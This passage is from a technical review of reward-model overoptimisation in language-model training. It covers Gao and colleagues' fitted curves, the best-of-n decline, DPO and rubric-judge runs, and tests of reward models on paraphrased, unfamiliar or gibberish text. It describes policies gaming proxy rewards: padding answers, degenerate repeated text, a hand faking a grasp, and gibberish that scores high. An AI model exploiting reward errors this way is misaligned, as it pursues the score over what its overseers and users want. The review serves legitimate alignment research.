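The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues had this policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts, scored both with the gold model, and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

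They then optimised against each frozen proxy, with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one comparison where the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. To make the proxies comparable, they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

The comparisons use only text the policy wrote before any optimisation, so the two senses of "out-of-distribution" nearly coincide here. This keeps the experiment simple, but it also means the results can't show which of the two matters.

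### The fitted curves

Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The two coefficients are easiest to interpret when the gold reward is divided by $d$, which gives the average gain per unit of distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this average starts at $\alpha$ and drops by $\beta$ with each further unit of $d$. For PPO, it equals $\alpha$ at $d=1$ and drops by $\beta$ whenever $d$ grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A high $\alpha$ therefore means that the average gain is large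 early in optimisation, and a high $\beta$ means that it falls quickly.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. With invented coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, gold reward would peak 1.25 standard deviations above the start, at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. It would return to its starting level at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples.

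The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. It falls more gently than the best-of-$n$ curve, with gold reward returning to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence rather than four times. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the PPO formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They tried forms with a finite slope there, but these extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

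The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment with 60,000 samples, at 10 nats. The formula predicted the gold scores in that experiment well. The proxy scores were harder to model, and neither formula fit them satisfactorily.

Neither formula refers to unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues expected unfamiliar text to account for most of $\beta$, but they did not test this. Testing it would require comparing the proxy's accuracy on responses from early and late in optimisation, whereas their curves track average scores. A fixed error on text that the starting model already writes can produce the same hump, as in Gans's three-response example.

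### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

For PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ fit proxy reward models of every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. A larger proxy had little effect on the early gains, but it made the peak later and higher. For best-of-$n$ sampling, both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count.

Gao and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ falls because larger reward models are more robust, meaning that they stay more accurate on text outside their training distribution. But a larger proxy can also copy the gold model more exactly on ordinary responses. This reduction in misspecification would flatten the curve too, so the fall in $\beta$ is not by itself good evidence for the distribution-shift explanation.

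To study the effect of data quantity, the team kept the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons raised the gold reward and made its decline milder, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly than they had with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Extra training steps did not make up for the lack of varied comparisons, since four passes through the same 2,000 gave a loss of 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

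The team also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. The gold scores after best-of-1,000 sampling supported this, though the team called the evidence weak. The result deserves more attention than they gave it, because the validation comparisons came from the same policy as the training comparisons and so measure accuracy on familiar text. If that accuracy predicts a proxy's robustness to optimisation, then errors on familiar text either cause much of the damage or correlate closely with the errors that do.

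Policy size had less effect than might be expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-$n$ sampling did, both to raise gold reward and to lower it through over-optimization. The gold reward curves were much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher. If distance from the starting model determined the damage, PPO should have done worse throughout.

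### When every response is the starting model's own

In this experiment, the best-of-$n$ results are the most informative about the role of unfamiliar text, because gold reward falls even though the starting model generated every selected response.

The selected responses become more unusual as $n$ grows. On average, the best of $n$ samples scores higher than all but a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the starting model's responses to that prompt. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 responses. About 10,600 of them would rank as high for their own prompts as a typical best-of-16 choice, 180 as high as a best-of-1,000 choice, and three as high as a best-of-60,000 choice. At the largest $n$, responses that rank as high as the selected ones are rare under the starting model, and the proxy's training data contains very few of them. Missing data is a much less plausible explanation for a decline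 that begins at small $n$.

The responses need not look strange even at large $n$. Gao and colleagues list the choices that a 12-million-parameter proxy produced for a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Samples | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
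| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores for a single question are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The later answers are grammatical and sober in tone. They are wrong in ordinary ways, unlike the gymnastics summary with its misspelled pleas.

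*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-$n$ results got worse beyond 16 samples with 25% label noise, which is about the level of disagreement among real annotators. This decline may not be due to out-of-distribution generation, because noisy labels also make a reward model less accurate on familiar text. At 16 samples, the KL divergence is only 1.8 nats, and the selected responses are still common ones.

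*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with public models, using 1,000 prompts and 12,600 responses per prompt from Pythia, a small model. Gold reward could fall even when the labels had no noise, and it fell more clearly with noise or with less training data. In some cases it fell from the first increase in $n$. By the covariance identity, an immediate fall means that the proxy, on balance, ranks the starting model's ordinary responses in the wrong order before any drift has happened, so drift cannot explain the fall.

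A recent analysis explains the full rise and fall without any appeal to unfamiliar text. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with checkable answers. Best-of-$n$ sampling succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and scores of incorrect ones follow another with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The top score among many draws grows roughly as $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so a larger spread eventually outweighs a lower mean. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first improves and later falls towards zero. The incorrect responses catch up after about $n^\star$ samples, where the two top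 scores are equal:

$$\sqrt{2\log n^\star}=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

$n^\star$ is about seven when correct responses have a one-point lead and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 260 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3. This is consistent with the earlier result that jointly normal errors cannot produce a hump, because here the size of the error depends on whether the response is correct.

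Yano and colleagues used six public reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model in mathematics and programming. Correct responses had a higher mean score, and incorrect ones often had a larger variance. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory allows. The responses all came from the models' ordinary sampling, but the reward models were trained on other data, so some responses may have been out of distribution for them from the start. This could even be why scores for incorrect responses vary so much. Still, the result shows that accuracy can fall without any change in the kind of text the model writes.

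In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue the opposite, that large $n$ selects atypical responses on which the reward model is unreliable. They tested the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Best-of-$n$ accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

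In one example, the response the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong calculation about laundry that ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty's success is weaker evidence for distribution shift than it appears, because choosing the most typical response without using the reward model did nearly as well, with a peak of 81.3%. On two harder benchmarks, this method did better than the combined score. Typical responses are evidently more likely to be correct, so penalising atypical ones would help whatever kind of text the reward model scores wrongly. Yu and colleagues also trained their detector on Llama's own responses, as a substitute for the reward model's training data, so it measures something closer to how rare a response is under the starting model than to how unfamiliar it is to the reward model.

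Best-of-$n$ sampling thus separates rarity under the starting model from unfamiliarity to the reward model, which Gao and colleagues' PPO runs do not. A decline can begin at 16 samples or fewer, so it doesn't require outputs that are rare under the starting model. Unfamiliarity to the reward model may still be a cause wherever the reward model's training data did not come from the starting model, and it probably contributes when $n$ is in the tens of thousands.

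### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the expected gain in true quality satisfies

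$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound has two parts, with separate proofs. The proof for the KL budget combines a standard inequality between averages under two distributions with the shape of the normal curve, which gives a gain of at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. Choosing $t$ to minimize this expression gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit arises because the qualities are independent, so comparisons provide no information about a response that does not appear in them, and choosing such a response brings no expected gain. A policy can at best pick the best of the relevant responses that do appear. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparison sets for which a policy comes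 within a constant factor of the bound.

By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. The ceiling rises slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises it by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from Nvidia and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them off, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved on 128 other prompts, using either best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 responses or the exponential tilt on the same pool. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

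A straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well in the main test (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions are almost linearly related over this range, so if one fits well, the other should too. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but the exact law is less certain. The experiment trained no policies, so it provides no direct evidence about PPO.

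The fit also supports the formula more than the mechanism. The prompts were new, so none of the evaluated responses appeared in the comparisons, and the theory, read literally, would allow no gain. The gains occurred because the proxies generalised from one prompt to another, which the model represents only through the loosely defined $p$. The theory also cannot explain text that ends up worse than the starting model's. In the theory, responses missing from the comparisons are, on average, as good as typical ones, so drifting towards them can erase earlier gains but cannot reduce quality below the starting model's. Quality can fall below that level only if unfamiliar text is worse than average or the proxy misjudges familiar text.

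### Rubrics in place of a learned reward model

In a newer form of training, a general-purpose language model checks each response against a list of written criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as satisfied. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

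The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. The decline was larger in a run on science questions, where the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues call these evaluations "out-of-distribution", meaning that the benchmark's prompts and criteria were absent from training. The term does not tell us whether the answers were unusual for the proxy judge. No one had fitted that judge to the starting model's responses, so there was no set of comparisons for the policy to drift away from. Some of the late answers were still odd. They consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions all of them reached the length limit.

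The proxy judge's mistakes were mostly too lenient, and errors this one-sided push training in one direction. At step 600 on the medical benchmark, the proxy judge gave a pass where the gold judge gave a fail on 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%.

One remedy was to drop a random share of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. With about half the criteria dropped, scores peaked at almost the same level but then fell less. The average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical questions, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science. This would be expected if the policy had been exploiting particular criteria that the judge passes too easily. But dropping criteria also kept the policy's writing more varied, so it may have helped partly by keeping the answers more ordinary. Nearly every configuration had only one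 training run.

### A downturn without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no reward model and no sampling during training. It relies on the tilt formula read backwards: any policy implies a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ is again the price of KL divergence. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

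$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same difference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, at seven values of $\beta$. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than those in the dataset.

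Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for all three methods. With loose KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

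Rafailov and colleagues explain this as a form of distribution shift. The loss depends only on how training changes the relative probabilities of the responses in each comparison. Suppose the starting model writes three responses equally often, and labellers compared the first two twice, with one win each. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives those two equal probability. The policy could write each of them half the time, or it could write each 1% of the time and the third response, which nobody compared, 98% of the time.

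A toy experiment tested whether training moves probability onto outputs absent from the data. It used a small network that makes three choices in a row, with three options each. The network was trained on three example paths and then on a single comparison between paths. All three training methods moved substantial probability onto paths that appeared nowhere in the data, and the probability of the compared paths often fell. Repeated DPO runs produced different final probabilities, as one would expect if the loss does not determine a unique solution.

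Another finding fits this account. Among models trained with DPO or SLiC, those that more accurately predicted the preferred response in the comparisons did not have better win rates, so a model's accuracy on the comparisons was a poor guide to the quality of what it would write.

The toy problem shows that probability can leak onto text outside the data, but its paths do not differ in quality, so it can't show that the leaked text is worse. Rafailov and colleagues did not check whether the later summaries were less familiar than the earlier ones. They also found signs of a cruder error, in which the implied reward tracked the length of the summary, especially in the smaller models. Familiar text also varies in length, so this error can occur there too. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the downturn.

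### What a simulated judge cannot show

A gold reward model is a neural network that makes errors. In the riddle above, it scored the pothole higher than the sponge. It learned from comparisons of ordinary responses, so when PPO moves a policy far from such text, the gold score may be as much of an extrapolation as the proxy score. A fall in gold reward is then evidence, but not proof, that people would like the text less.

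Errors shared by the reward model and the simulated judge are a further problem, because they would not show up as a gap between the two models' scores and so would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and say their results might not transfer, partly because reward models may be correlated. If both models overrate long answers, for example, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve.

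Yang and colleagues chose judges from different companies, which should help. They argue that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down without bending it. That holds for a judge that is equally harsh on everything. But a judge that is too harsh on headers and lists would bend the curve as those became more common, and Yang and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out such errors.

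A simulated judge may also be too easy to imitate. A 3-billion-parameter proxy can come close to a 6-billion-parameter gold model of the same family, but nobody knows how closely any single score can match the judgements of people who disagree with one another. The benefits of larger reward models could therefore be smaller with human labels. Gao and colleagues also used labels without noise, which makes the gold model easier to imitate.

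Tasks with checkable answers avoid these difficulties. When accuracy on GSM8K falls from 79.3% to 71.5%, more of the answers are wrong, so the downturn is not an artefact of simulated judges, at least for best-of-$n$ sampling on mathematics. However, developers most need human feedback for tasks without checkable answers.

No choice of gold model can reveal mistakes in human judgement, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues regard the mismatch between labels and what people actually want as a second source of overoptimisation, which their experiment leaves out. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback merely to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same labellers' judgements would probably have scored that as a success. This omission matters when comparing the two explanations because it excludes one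 of the main causes of misspecification from the experiment.

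## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar text

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model judges unfamiliar responses less accurately than familiar ones. They took responses that a policy generated during PPO training, grouped them by familiarity, and measured the reward model's accuracy on each group.

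### Responses written during training

The set-up resembles that of Gao and colleagues. A gold model built on Llama 3 8B labelled 30,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. PPO then trained Alpaca-7B, an open chat model, to score highly on the smaller models.

To estimate which text the comparisons cover, Dai and colleagues kept the reward model's next-token prediction layer, which developers normally discard. They trained it on the responses in the comparisons while the scoring layer learned the preferences. At each point in a response, this layer estimates how likely each possible next token would be in the reward model's training data. Since no token's probability is exactly zero, they counted a token as unsupported if its probability was below one in 10,000, and a response as unsupported if it contained any such token. Unlike the KL divergence, this measure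 is based on the reward model's own training data.

They then paired each response with one that the starting model had written for the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model and the gold model preferred the same one. Guessing would give 50% agreement. They ran the experiment with three random seeds:

| Training run | Agreement, supported responses | Agreement, unsupported responses | Difference in points |
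|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| Second | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| Third | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

Agreement on supported responses was about as high as on held-out comparisons, and the share of unsupported responses grew during training. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model becomes less reliable on the unfamiliar text that training produces.

The two groups probably differ in other ways, however, including length. If every token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response has a 10% chance of containing at least one unsupported token, and a 500-token response has a 39% chance. Under PPO the responses grew until they neared the maximum length, so long responses from late in training probably make up much of the unsupported group. A reward model that overrates long responses on familiar text would make more mistakes on this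 group even if unfamiliarity did not reduce its accuracy.

The pairing also makes the reward model's measured accuracy depend on the policy's quality. Late in training, the proxy reward is high, so the reward model probably scores the policy's response above the starting model's in nearly every pair. If it always does, its agreement with the gold model is the share of pairs in which the gold model also scores the policy's response higher. Agreement of 58% would then mean that the policy beats the starting model 58% of the time, and any decline in the policy's quality, whatever its cause, would lower measured accuracy. Pairs also become harder to rank as the policy's quality falls back towards the starting model's, because the two responses are then about equally good. A cleaner test would match supported and unsupported pairs by length and by the difference in their gold scores before comparing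 accuracy.

### Reward models away from home

Tests on fixed sets of labelled comparisons avoid the pairing problem because no policy changes during the test. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary ("explicit") reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more probable DPO training has made it.

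Researchers fine-tuned three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters separately on each of three comparison datasets. They then tested each fine-tuned model on held-out comparisons from its training dataset and on five other datasets, which included chat, web-based question answering and summaries. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, accuracy fell from 76.6% on the training dataset's held-out comparisons to 66.3% on the other datasets for explicit reward models, and from 76.7% to 63.5% for implicit ones. The drop ranged from 3.4 to 14.2 points for explicit models and from 7.5 to 18.5 points for implicit ones.

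Some of the drop may only reflect harder test sets. The results for one of the language models, Gemma-2B, allow a fairer comparison, because three of the datasets served for both training and testing. These are the accuracies of its explicit reward models:

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
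| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Each column uses the same test questions and varies only the training data. Training on another dataset lowers the score by about 10 points on average, and harder questions cannot explain that drop. But the reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Chatbot Arena as the one trained on Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback is much larger and draws its prompts from many sources, which may have helped the reward model handle conversations outside its training data.

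The datasets also differ in who labelled them. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, while people chose them in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A reward model that predicted GPT-4's choices perfectly would still get some of the human labels wrong, because GPT-4 and people sometimes prefer different responses. This would lower its measured accuracy even if the unfamiliar text itself caused no errors.

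Lin and colleagues controlled for this in a smaller test. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had further preference training, and had GPT-4 label the new pairs as it had labelled the originals. The implicit reward model again did worse than the explicit one. When each type of reward model labelled new responses for two further rounds of DPO, the policy trained on the explicit model's labels also did better, with a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit model's labels.

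### Why the same text can be unfamiliar to one reward model only

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap between the two types to how each computes its score. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, its internal representation, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose training adjusts only the weights. One step on a comparison between a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ then changes the score of any other response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

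$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\rangle .$$

The bracketed term is large when the model represents $\bar y$ more like the preferred response than the rejected one. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of the preferred response also rises in score, even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward is a sum of the log probabilities of particular tokens. Tokens that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so training that makes one wording more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely.

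Razin and colleagues checked this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement, trained explicit and implicit reward models on them, and then tested the models on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models usually scored the disagreeing paraphrase higher and ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

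Their tests on real datasets, averaged over six language models, show how much depends on the kind of change:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
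| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An explicit reward model trained on mathematics kept its accuracy on a second mathematics benchmark but fell to chance on chat and code. An implicit model trained on the same comparisons fell to chance on the second mathematics benchmark as well as on chat and code. Distance from the training data therefore cannot by itself predict whether a reward model will fail, because the features the model uses also matter. The explicit type is not always safer. Among models trained on chat, the implicit ones scored ten points higher on mathematics and code.

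### The same responses in other words

Rewording controls for difficulty most cleanly, because researchers can test the same pair of responses before and after the change. In the chat rows above, the explicit reward models lost 8.7 points under paraphrase and translation. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Some were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were deliberately confusing, such as a comment reading "bad" after each line of correct code. In principle, none of the changes affected which response was better.

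Wu and colleagues tested ten highly ranked reward models on text changed in 28 ways. All ten lost accuracy, and under some of the more adversarial changes accuracy fell below chance. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that did best on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Natural rewording lowered accuracy less. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 points on ordinary chat and 12 on safety questions, while the average loss on chat over all the changes was 15 points.

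One of their changes swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics questions, where every correct solution presents its answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one presents it under a heading. The swap lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The reward model had evidently relied on the format as well as the mathematics, so it was already misspecified on the original questions, where the format inflated its score.

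In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models became less confident, as well as whether their rankings changed, when the text was altered. For each pair of responses, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability that the model assigned to the correct preference, and recorded how far it fell when they altered the prompt or the responses. They divided the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls to get an effect size, which is positive when confidence drops on average. They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of alteration.

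On chat, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered confidence in 20 of the 26 reward models, and translating the responses did so in 22. Noise in the prompts, such as typing errors or a stray web link, lowered it less. Four reward models showed no significant loss under any of the ten changes, and some changes raised confidence. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, lost confidence when responses were translated (effect size 0.55) but gained it when they were rewritten in structured Markdown, with headings and lists (−0.49). The reward models' confidence changed much less on mathematics and code than on chat or safety.

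Some loss of confidence may be reasonable, since a human judge might also care less about which answer is better if the question is in English and both answers are in another language. Paraphrasing has a similar weakness, because a capable model may improve a clumsy answer when rewriting it and so narrow the difference between the two responses. Wu and colleagues found their paraphrases reasonable in small manual checks, but could not guarantee that they kept the exact meaning.

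Both groups also tested whether this fragility affects the policies or responses that a reward model selects. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with small losses and five with large ones, and used PPO to train two policies against each, one on ordinary prompts and responses and one on altered ones. GPT-5 compared the two policies, with instructions to ignore style and language. The larger a reward model's measured loss, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against the one trained on ordinary text, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The ten reward models came from the two ends of the scale, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would in a random sample.

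Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This cut its average loss of accuracy on altered chat questions from 15.3 points to 7.9, but lowered its accuracy on the original questions by 3 points. Although the training used only paraphrases, it also helped with very different kinds of changes. The researchers then used this reward model and a standard one to pick the best of 64 responses or to select responses for fine-tuning. A language-model judge preferred the results from the more robust model in up to 59% of cases.

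### Unfamiliar text and overrated text

Ranking accuracy can fall because the reward model scores the worse response too high or the better one too low, and the drop alone doesn't show which happened. Even overestimates are harmless if they are uniform, since adding two points to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the ranking nor the optimal policy.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) measured score inflation separately from loss of sensitivity to correctness. The study tested five process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, on 4,687 solutions altered in ways that left the correctness of the steps unchanged. The models failed in different ways. Math-Shepherd reacted most strongly to changes of position, with a score-inflation rate of 32.8% and a fall of 0.152 in the correlation between its scores and correctness. Reward models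 can therefore overestimate altered text, at least in mathematics.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a leading reward model gave random strings of tokens an average score of −3.42, GPT-5's answers an average of +17.48, and gibberish selected for its high score an average above +33. Random strings and selected gibberish are both far from anything in a set of human comparisons, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the high scores, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

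Selection can make the difference even when a reward model is too harsh on unfamiliar text as a whole. Suppose all of a policy's responses are equally good and one in a hundred is unfamiliar. Scores for familiar responses are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Scores for unfamiliar responses are 3 points too low on average but much more erratic, with a standard deviation of 2. (Assume that both kinds of error follow a normal distribution.)

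Among 100 responses, the highest-scoring familiar one is typically scored about 1.25 points too high, and the single unfamiliar one has only a 2% chance of exceeding that. Among 100,000 responses, the highest-scoring familiar one is scored about 2.2 points too high, but the highest of the thousand unfamiliar ones is scored about 3.5 points too high. Selecting from enough responses therefore picks an unfamiliar one because of the error in its score. Yano and colleagues described the same competition between a higher average and a wider spread for correct and incorrect answers.

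The example also shows why a loss of accuracy matters even if the reward model does not overrate responses on average. Dai and colleagues' figures do not establish that the model scored unsupported responses too high on average, but they are consistent with more erratic scores. When errors are more widely spread, selecting the highest-scoring responses tends to favor those with larger overestimates.

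When a reward model gives most unfamiliar text low scores, reinforcement learning reaches the overrated exceptions only if the policy happens to sample one or can move toward one through text with steadily rising scores. Gibberish selected for its high scores proves that a reward model can make enormous errors, but not that ordinary training would reach them, since training starts from fluent text and usually includes a KL penalty. Overrated text that still reads as ordinary language is easier to reach, and Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bukharin and others that found such text.

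In some runs, training does not lead the policy to answers that the reward model overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a language-model judge supplied the rewards and an answer key showed which answers were correct. The policy, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, and none of these answers had been used to calibrate the judge. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout. The answers grew longer, but the added length did not raise their reward.

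The run lasted only 100 steps, so the answers may not have moved far from the kind the judge scored reliably. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the decline began only after about step 240, although steps in different set-ups are not strictly comparable. Their judge was also lenient, whereas this one was slightly too strict. A policy can still exploit individual answers that a strict judge overrates, but this policy did not produce enough of them to raise the average reward above its true value.

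## Measurements of the text that trained models produce

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar text matter in training only if the policy starts to write such text and people like that text less. Samples from overtrained models give preliminary evidence on whether both happen.

### Samples of degraded text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report an extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one test, they used no KL penalty and took the reward from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The policy continued two unrelated passages with almost the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave such text a 99.97% chance of being positive.

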